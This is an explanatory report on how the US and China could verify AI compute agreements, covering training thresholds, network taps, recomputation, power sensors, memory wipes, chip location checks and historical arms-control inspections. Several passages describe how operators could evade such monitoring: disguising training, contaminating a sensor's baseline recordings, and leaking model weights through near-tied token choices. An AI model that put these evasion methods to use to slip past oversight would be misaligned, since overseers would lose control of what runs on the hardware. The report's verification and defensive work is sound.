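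Researchers' treaty proposals vary even more. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the limits above which training would be banned range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites cannot detect clusters that small, so such a rule would depend almost entirely on tracing the chips.

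### Why thresholds age

A threshold in operations is meant to stand for an ability, such as planning a serious cyberattack. The link weakens as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

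| H100-class chips | Days needed today | Days needed after one year | Days needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 48 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 480 | 80 |

Today 10,000 hidden chips are a manageable risk, because the cheats would have to keep them secret for about 290 days during the run. A year later they would need only 48 days. After two years, 1,000 chips could finish in under three months, and a site that small is very hard to tell from its neighbours. These later runs would not break a rule that forbids runs above 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would make up for about 15 months of progress at this rate, but more data centres would then be able to break it, so inspectors would have more of them to watch.

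The example favours the cheats by assuming that they know the latest methods, which companies try to keep secret, and that these methods work as well on small runs as on large ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many do not. In an illustration with invented numbers, a technique that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient makes one of 10²⁰ only a tenth more efficient. A hidden run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would probably be large enough to get most of the benefit, but a run on a few dozen chips would not be.

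On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave the best evidence so far that the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. In March 2025 the company had said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. On the same day as Kaplan's paper, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside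 regulation, according to IT之家.

This is a problem for outside verification as well as for the threshold. Only four days earlier, Sacks had put the leading models near 10²⁷ operations. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic's largest models may be among the exceptions, but people who follow the industry closely had clearly misjudged many of the other models. Analysts who can measure a building from space may still badly misestimate the training done inside it.

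backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was gloomier, calling the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The post singled out Plan A, a proposal under which publishing new training methods is considered safe because monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad the news is depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since would cut this by about two-thirds. On those guesses, an equally strong model would still need 10²⁶ operations, or 290 days on 10,000 hidden chips. Nesov's argument is fair, but it holds only until training methods improve again.

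### What a count can still show

Compute declarations would be more useful if they put less weight on single training runs. Developers also need chips to test ideas, generate training data and run finished models, and a company that uses thousands of AI agents for research needs a great many. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a state declared each large developer's total computing and updated the figure every few months, its rival would have a fair idea of who could compete at the frontier. A sudden jump in the figure would also be a reason to ask questions, however efficient the developer had become.

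A country's total computing is less informative, because companies other than the frontier developers still use most of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It would help to know how developers divide their own computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this and that outside evaluators monitor the figures, which satellites cannot check.

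Better measures of ability have the same weakness. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It tracks a model's ability more directly than compute does, though it misses what the model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies set common limits on it. But a rival state could not measure it without access to the model or a trustworthy report from someone with access. It may therefore be worth keeping an outdated threshold that outsiders can partly check alongside a better one that they cannot.

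### Why each side might refuse

An honest declaration by China could incriminate Chinese companies. If China listed a type of Nvidia chip that Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell to Chinese buyers, American officials would know that someone had evaded export controls, and how successfully. If it left those chips out, its first declaration would be false. China could instead report only a total in H100-equivalents, which would combine Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. This would avoid revealing the evasion, but American analysts could no longer compare the entries with sales records, which are their best check.

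A national total would expose China's shortage of chips. But Beijing publishes national figures when they show growth, so it does not treat every number as secret. A breakdown by developer and site would be much more sensitive, because it would show American officials which companies were closest to running out.

The United States would reveal the size of its lead in computing. Tao cites estimates that it has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing, roughly five times China's share, and that its advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Much of this is already public, since American data centres need permits and companies like to publicise them. But an official declaration would give Beijing an authoritative number to cite when arguing that a limit on AI would lock in American superiority. It would also show how much American computing depends on a few sites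 that an enemy could attack. The military and intelligence agencies would want their own data centres left out of the declaration.

American companies would object too, because they treat their training compute as a trade secret. McCandlish admitted that publishing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively, but judged the subject too important to keep them secret. Other companies may disagree. A rival government would also want exact figures for individual models, and Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models.

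The two states could start by declaring sites above 100 MW, which satellites can already see. For each site, they would give the location, a range for the power supply, and whether it was operating. This would reveal little that the other state could not already find out, and it would give both some practice in comparing a rival's declarations with their own satellite images. Declarations of chip types, smaller sites and rented computing could come later, once Washington had decided what to do about the smuggled chips it was bound to find.

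## Could each side check what the other's data centres are doing without seeing the models?

Researchers have designed ways for a state to prove some facts about the work in its data centres without showing anyone its models. They have tested parts of these designs on a few chips. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system would work in a large data centre against a government determined to cheat.

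Suppose American inspectors want to check a declared data centre in Guizhou, and Beijing agrees on condition that they never see the models, the customers' data or the training methods. Chinese officials might want to prove one of these claims:

1. The chips only serve a finished model and do not train a new one.
2. The model being served is the one that passed the agreed tests.
3. A training run follows the plan that China declared.

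*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the British hardware firm Amodo, gives similar examples. The first claim would matter if the two countries agreed to pause training, the second if they agreed to test models before release, and the third if they agreed to limit the size or content of training runs.

### Recording the work without revealing it

Inspectors could check all three claims in roughly the same way. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes one scheme, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes it more fully. The scheme is easiest to follow through a single request, such as a customer in Chengdu asking a chatbot to summarise a contract.

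The request enters the data centre through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. Technicians have fitted a network tap to every such fibre. The tap's main part is a splitter, a simple piece of glass that copies the traffic by sending some of the light down a second fibre. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, operators can add taps to any existing data centre, either at its edge or between the machines inside.

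A small processor then turns the copied traffic into hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash again, but working backwards from the hash to the data is infeasible, and changing even one word of the data would give a completely different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. This commits the operator to the record, because an altered version would no longer match the hash. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the Chinese side can confirm that only hashes are going out.

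Later, the inspectors pick a random sample of hashes and ask for the data behind them. The operator loads the data, the model and its settings into a computer in a sealed room on the site. The computer checks that the data match the hashes, then runs the customer's request through the model again to see whether the same answer comes out, a step called recomputation. Only the result, match or mismatch, leaves the room. If it is a match, the inspectors have learned that the declared model produced the answer, without seeing the contract, the answer or the model.

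For the second claim, whoever tested the model would also take a hash of its weights, and the computer in the sealed room would check that the weights it was running matched that hash. Otherwise the operator could have a harmless model tested and serve a different one.

### How many checks are enough?

If inspectors re-run a random 1 per cent of the recorded work units, someone who falsifies one unit has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, but the chance falls to about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰) for someone who falsifies 300.

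The number of checks does not have to grow with the size of the data centre. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are a million records or a billion. If 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to find one with similar confidence.

Serious cheating would also involve far more than 300 units. A 290-day training run on 10,000 H100s would use 70 million chip-hours. If the operator recorded them all as ordinary customer service, inspectors who re-ran only one chip-hour in 10 million would expect to find seven false records. Their chance of finding none would be about 0.1 per cent.

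*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state secretly breaking a treaty has to stay hidden every time, unlike a hacker, who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. This helps inspectors deter cheating, provided that a mismatch has consequences and that there is a record of everything the chips did.

### Work that never enters the record

An operator could train a model on the same servers at night without sending any data from the training through a tapped fibre. Checking a sample of the records would not reveal this, because none of the records would be false. A tap at the edge of the data centre is meant to make it hard to get the results out, but it does not stop the training itself.

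Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would make it harder to smuggle information through network traffic. Packets of internet traffic contain fields, such as padding, whose content hardly matters, so a cheat could hide a message in them. The gateway overwrites these fields. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for some months, but they have not yet built or tested one. Information could still bypass the gateway through radio signals, power cables or a disk carried by an employee, so somebody would have to watch the building as well.

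Measuring the current that chips draw could reveal hidden training more directly. Training a model loads a chip differently from running a finished one, so the chip draws current in a different pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a sensor clamped around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200. Kimpson gave a program recordings of the permitted work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, and the program then flagged whatever looked unfamiliar. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among customers' requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

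Kimpson also found an easy way to stop the sensor from detecting well-disguised training. The program's alarm level depended on 340 five-second recordings of permitted work, about 28 minutes in total. When 90 seconds of training got into those recordings, the program no longer detected the best-disguised run at all. It also raised fewer false alarms, so nothing looked wrong. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the program still caught almost all of it. Inspectors would therefore need to be present when the operator made the recordings, and to test the sensor with training disguised nearly as well as a cheat would disguise it.

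Another approach is to teach the program to recognise training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) does this with measurements of electrical current, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from the chip itself. According to Kimpson, their programs identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. But when an operator mixed a light form of training with other work, the detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's method also did badly until they added a second test. Kimpson's near-perfect result did not cover this disguise, which worked best against the other methods. That result also comes from one chip running a model of 168 million parameters, whereas frontier developers train much larger models across many thousands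 of chips.

Inspectors could also have the operator erase the servers periodically, which would destroy any half-trained secret model. The operator fills the memory with numbers the inspectors choose, then has about a millisecond to report the numbers at randomly chosen locations. A server that had kept something else there could not work out the missing numbers in time. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. The 15 terabytes of disks could take more than a day. All the machines would have to be wiped at once, because otherwise the operator could move the secret model from one to another. Few companies would accept losing a day's work in a whole data centre very often, so Amodo is looking at ways to wipe disks in parallel or keep them apart from the servers.

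### Calculations that do not repeat exactly

Recomputation is not simple, because a model can give different answers to the same question. AI chips round off numbers at every step, so a result can change with the order in which they add numbers, and that order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which engineers gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. If each side required exact matches, it would often accuse honest operators of cheating.

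Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tell harmless differences from suspicious ones. A chatbot normally chooses each token partly by chance, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the sealed computer uses the same seed, it generates the same random numbers, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. The remaining differences are mostly between close alternatives. A different model, or a version of the same one that needs less computing, produces larger differences and more of them. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, to recognise a model compressed to save computing. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

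A cheat could hide a message in the tokens that don't match by choosing between the close alternatives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about a tenth of a bit per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the data centre is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer, but the leak is still by far the largest that remains in their design.

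The best remedy is to make the calculations repeat exactly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made progress on this in April 2026, when it published software that gives the same result regardless of how many requests the chips are handling, apparently with little loss of speed. It uses the software in a frontier model. Operators would also have to log details such as which software version they ran. If other developers adopted similar software, inspectors could treat almost any difference between the original and repeated results as a reason to ask questions.

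Even then, a mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated, because hardware faults and bugs in the checking software can also cause mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Inspectors could not treat every fault as a violation without the agreement soon collapsing, but the checks would deter nobody if the operator could blame every mismatch on a fault. The two states would need a trial period to learn how often honest errors occur before they relied on the results.

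### Replaying parts of a training run

Inspectors can repeat short stretches of a training run, though they cannot repeat the whole of one that occupied 100,000 chips for a month. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method in which the developer saves copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals and commits to them with hashes. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random. For each, they load the earlier copy, repeat the training steps on the declared data, and measure how far the result is from the next saved copy. The choice depends on random numbers generated only after the developer has committed, so the developer can't predict which stretches will be checked and do only those honestly. The developer can delete most of the copies as the run goes on, which saves a great deal of storage.

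Rounding causes trouble here too, because small differences build up over many steps. *OVIG* (2026) deals with honest runs whose results differ because they used different kinds of chip. This would matter between the United States and China, since a Chinese developer might train on Huawei's chips while the machine in the sealed room used Nvidia's. *OVIG* does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running record that training software uses to adjust each weight.

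A successful replay shows that the saved copies came from the declared steps and data, but not that the developer trained nothing else on other chips. A person or program would still have to judge whether the data were acceptable. A developer might also write code or prepare data that behaves well only in the parts inspectors repeat. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the problems researchers still have to solve.

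The second of the three claims is the closest to being provable, because inspectors can check each answer separately and need only a short piece of text. The first is harder because it means proving that something did not happen. The third requires the operator to put its most valuable secrets into the sealed room, including unfinished weights, training data and code.

### What states could verify with today's equipment

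In 2025, Harack and colleagues, most of them outside government and many at Oxford, judged which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | If states began now | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
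| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The talks and the incident channel the two governments agreed in 2026 are closest to the first row, where existing equipment is enough. All three claims about the data centre in Guizhou belong in the fourth. For that row, Harack and colleagues would install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, which both sides would verify, to analyse what the devices recorded. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that better methods would soon allow much more capable models from the same computing. The "yes" is therefore fairly encouraging, though it depends on work that has barely started.

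Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others:

1. security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do;
2. network taps;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, together with recomputation;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

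They think that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But until engineers solve a long list of problems, a capable state could probably get around the first three. The other three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. The layers may also be less independent than they appear, because taps and sensors both need a trusted place to recompute the work, and a flaw there would weaken both.

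People on the site can do some of the jobs that the technology cannot yet do. Engineers do not know how to make a box that a rival's intelligence service could never open unnoticed, so the draft on LessWrong assumes that cameras, sensors or a mixed team of guards would watch the equipment. Inspectors can also check the racks for a cable that bypasses the taps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as possible now and cites earlier research that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. However, visits take a great deal of labour and reveal little about what the chips do between them. People also have to be in the building more often when the devices are less mature, and their presence is what the host would most like to avoid.

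### The pilots of 2026

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm aims to show the whole sequence of recording, sampling and recomputation for a model that serves requests. Its article on pacing describes the pilot but gives no results. Amodo also hosts the chip on which Kimpson measured current.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a test in Europe at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computers. According to its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version will add monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s between them, while the servers continue their normal work. Lucid wants to check where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded on them. Part of its equipment compares the chips' activity with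 a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt, without keeping the traffic.

The most useful feature of Lucid's plan is that the institute will attack the system. The institute will decide how to do this without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be public even if they are bad. It will try to fake power readings, send data out through hidden channels and physically tamper with the machines. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project.

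One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be a good result for a first test, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a persistent error of 10 per cent could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a large training run. Lucid says that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

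It also reports Amodo's review of progress in the field, which found that the algorithms had improved a lot but rated work on securing the recomputation servers, making sure that the taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Nobody had begun testing a recomputation system by attacking it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, another post on LessWrong, similarly says that its author knew of no demonstration good enough to show that checks on inference would slow hidden training substantially.

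Very few people are working on this. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, the head of Amodo, estimated in August that about 15 engineers worldwide were doing so full-time and that the field had spent less than £15 million. He wants the British government to fund more of this work and admits that his firm would benefit. But even if the true figures were several times higher, the slow progress would be better evidence of how little effort has been made than of whether the problem can be solved.

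### The H20 dispute and chip location checks

Modern AI chips already have some built-in checks. A feature called attestation lets an outsider confirm that a chip is a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. A related feature, confidential computing, lets the outsider verify what code is running in a protected part of the chip. Lucid's test uses both. But the outsider has to trust the company that designed the chip, and Nvidia is subject to American law.

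China showed how little it trusts such chips in the summer of 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export controls, but Washington blocked its sale to China in April before relenting in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief argued that building them in would help hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence, but Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

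In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. In December Nvidia said that it had developed software that let data centre owners monitor where their chips were, and stressed that installing it was optional.

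A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least about 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy. The method also fails if someone has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in another device. Detecting an unauthorised move is one of Lucid's targets for its test, so the technology has yet to withstand the kind of attack it would face under a treaty.

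These checks would help American officials find smuggled chips, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is doing. They would also be one-sided, because American chips fill many Chinese data centres while American data centres use hardly any Chinese chips, leaving Beijing with almost nothing to track. The checks would be more even-handed if every chip, including Huawei's, reported to both governments or to an international body.

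### Whose machine goes in the sealed room?

The scheme needs a machine that both sides trust. It is hard to imagine Chinese officials accepting one from Nvidia after the H20 dispute, or American officials accepting one from Huawei. A joint team could design a new chip in the open and watch the factory make it. But Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could tamper with the chemistry of a few transistors without changing the visible layout. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

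The draft does without such a chip by having each state bring its own computer into the sealed room. Both computers run the same check, and each side sees the other's result before anything leaves. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones that contain no software, like the glass splitters and one-way fibre links. Either side could take one of these away at random and cut it open in a laboratory.

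Ordinary AI chips could still do the heavy computation. A small, simple computer would give them the customer's request and the model, but not the answer that the operator had recorded, and would then compare their answer with the recorded one. Even a chip that someone had tampered with could not fake a match without access to the recorded answer. Harack and colleagues discuss placing a jointly verified data centre on neutral ground. This might reassure the visitors, but the operator would have to send its models abroad. Under the draft, the models stay in the building where they already are.

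Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about it. The proofs are very slow to produce, taking about 800 seconds each on one chip for a model of 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. But inspectors need only a sample, and by the draft's estimates, 100 chips in a data centre of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the day's requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take an estimated ten times as much computation, but the draft extrapolates this figure from small models.

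The American computer in the room might report a mismatch while the Chinese one reports a match. The two states would need to agree beforehand on what to do in that case. The draft suggests revealing a little more at each stage of an investigation, starting with only the hashes of the disputed records.

Neither government has agreed to any of these designs, but they could test one together at little risk. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Amodo's head has called for similar experiments on AI in 2027. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a single rack of older chips running one of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so neither side would have to worry about theft, and each could try to fool the other's equipment.

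## What could a rival's inspectors learn inside an AI facility, and how can that be limited?

Inspectors in a working data centre could learn far more secrets than engineers who test a rack of old chips together, and some inspectors might report to an intelligence agency. A state has to show enough to prove that it is following a rule, but what it shows may help a rival to harm it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It gets worse when the information is more sensitive, or when a check reveals information unrelated to the agreement. It matters less if the rival's spies would have learned the same information anyway.

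### What different kinds of access expose

Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that people relying on their own senses would learn anything highly sensitive by walking through a data centre. Such visitors would mostly see the layout of the building, the equipment and how it is connected, which is what they came to check. But a visitor might leave a device behind, and inspectors who came back every day for months would get to know the staff and their routines. The table roughly ranks the secrets at risk, starting with those that a one-day visit would expose least.

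| What is at risk | An escorted visit of one day | A hidden device | Months of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing useful | Possibly the whole model, if the device could reach it and send it out | More chances to plant a device or recruit a helper |
| Training methods | Very little, unless staff talk | Conversations and messages | A good deal, from remarks and working habits |
| Customers, including the military | Perhaps a name on a door or a guarded room | Conversations and network traffic | Patterns of use |
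| Staff who might be recruited | Faces and a few names | Private complaints | Friendships |
| Security weaknesses | Some locks, guards and routines | More detail on the same things | A fairly full picture |
| Chip layout and cooling | Most of what there is to see | Little more | Changes over time |

No inspector could memorise a one-terabyte model. The main danger of a visit to where the weights are stored is that what inspectors notice about the guards or staff could help someone else steal the weights later. The facility's layout and cooling are the easiest things to see, but they matter less if the operator bought standard equipment. A company that designs its own chips and networks would have more to hide.

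Harack and colleagues advise states to keep military equipment away from AI data centres so that inspectors do not see it. Missiles are easy enough to keep elsewhere, but military customers' computing is harder to separate because it may run on the same chips as everyone else's.

### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM had no intelligence section, and Iraq was hiding things from it, so in 1992 it asked governments for help. The United States lent it a spy plane, and other countries sent experts, including a senior KGB officer from Russia, according to TIME. In 1995 a defector from Saddam Hussein's family revealed that the units hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped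 on those units to find weapons would also learn about his protection.

UNSCOM's inspectors at first carried radio scanners from Israel in their backpacks. By the end of 1997 this had become too dangerous, so American agencies built listening devices that could work unattended. US military intelligence planted them in Baghdad in March 1998 under cover of an UNSCOM team. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency. The Clinton administration said UNSCOM had asked for this help. Washington gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the recordings relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

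Another operation was harder to defend. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a Washington Post report that American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM in 1996 to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. According to the report, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, which intercepted messages, unrelated to banned weapons, between Iraqi commanders and their units. The White House and the State Department declined to comment.

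In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. American newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped choose the targets. Officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible targets, but a senior intelligence official said the information "helped us only moderately".

The spying reports badly damaged UNSCOM's standing, but they did not end the inspections, which Iraq had already banned in August 1998. The inspectors had also left before the bombing. A UN spokesman said the allegations, if true, would harm disarmament work worldwide, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. Butler, who was already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan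 from governments. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, with China, France and Russia abstaining, according to the Washington Institute.

The hidden antennas are the part of this story most relevant to AI, because the technicians put them in equipment that the inspectors had a good reason to install, and checks on data centres would also need cameras, taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those of the IAEA, which inspectors could check on site. A camera that stores its pictures until the inspectors return needs no transmitter, so a host that found an antenna inside would know that something was wrong.

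### How the superpowers prepared for each other's inspectors

Under the missile treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union both took precautions against spying. Before Soviet inspectors arrived at the Hercules plant in Magna, workers built a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the area the inspectors would monitor, and one road for all vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. All employees were trained in the treaty and in security, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the new American inspection agency, told the local press that escorts would always accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

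For inspections at other American sites, the escorts had only 16 hours' notice that a Soviet team was coming, and nine hours to get the team to a site once it had named one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. The American teams that met the visitors included counterintelligence officers, according to the newspaper's *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

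Many of the American inspectors had come from intelligence work. Scott Ritter, who worked at the agency and later became a leading UNSCOM inspector, recalls in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that several colleagues had served in a mission in East Germany whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces. The agency thought short inspections gave the Soviets little chance to recruit an American. Ritter was more worried about the team of 30 that would live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, and he won approval for random lie-detector tests and three counterintelligence officers there. The site's commander, Doug Englund, considered this lunacy. Lajoie settled the matter by agreeing to take one test and then quietly end the testing. The three officers would work under Englund.

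Votkinsk had been closed to foreigners. The Soviet authorities let the Americans travel up to 50 kilometres from it in their free time, but only with permission and an escort. The same official history notes that because the two sides had almost identical rights, how one treated its visitors affected how the other treated its own. This gave each host a reason not to be petty towards its visitors.

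Their worst quarrel was over CargoScan, a machine the treaty let the Americans use to X-ray railway wagons leaving Votkinsk. By Ritter's account, most of the delays in installing it were the Americans' fault, partly because they had not supplied the technical documents the treaty required. In March 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready without Soviet agreement. The Soviets refused to let them use it, and three missiles left the plant without being X-rayed before officials from both capitals settled the dispute. AI inspectors should expect similar trouble if they arrive with a sensor that the host has not had time to study.

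In 1990 the Pentagon set up a permanent programme to prepare American sites for foreign inspectors. Its members include the CIA and the FBI, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). Under *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), specialist teams assess a site's weaknesses and train its staff, and with approval they may also advise industrial sites outside the defence sector. An AI company expecting Chinese inspectors could start by seeking this advice.

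### One day in a Virginia data centre

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the most detailed rules for managed access, which apply to challenge inspections. Hosts may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. They may also ask inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. If hosts hide something, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it doesn't violate the convention, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

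Suppose similar rules applied when Chinese inspectors visited a data centre in Virginia to check a declaration of 24,000 H100s, in 750 racks of 32. Staff would clear the desks, wipe the whiteboards, turn off the status screens and cover any labels that name a customer the evening before. Research engineers would stay at home during the visit, while the chips kept running.

At the gate, the inspectors hand over their phones, watches and bags. They receive torches, tape measures and a camera that both sides have examined, and each side will get a copy of every picture. Escorts take them first to the electrical substation and the cooling plant. Twenty-four thousand H100s need about 24 megawatts, so if the equipment were built for 40, the inspectors would ask what else was on the site.

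Inside the facility, the inspectors count the racks along an agreed route and roll dice to choose 30. Technicians open these so that the inspectors can count the chips and check their type. If 10 per cent of the racks held something undeclared, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of opening at least one. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

One room is locked because a government agency rents it. The escorts refuse to open it, but they let the inspectors measure it from the outside and see the rating of its power supply. The rating is 200 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s, so the room cannot contain a large secret cluster. The inspectors never learn who the customer is, though they may guess.

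By evening, the inspectors can conclude that the declared number of chips was about right and that the site probably had no other large hall of them. They have also seen the floor plan, the cooling system and the faces of a dozen employees. They do not know what the chips were calculating or whether the operator has another data centre elsewhere.

Advance notice makes little difference to a count of chips. Even with the 25 hours that American escorts had in the missile inspections, an operator would struggle to move thousands of chips without anyone noticing the lorries. But the operator could stop a forbidden training run in seconds and resume it the next day. The rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention would allow even more time, because a host can get 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then delay their access for up to 108 hours.

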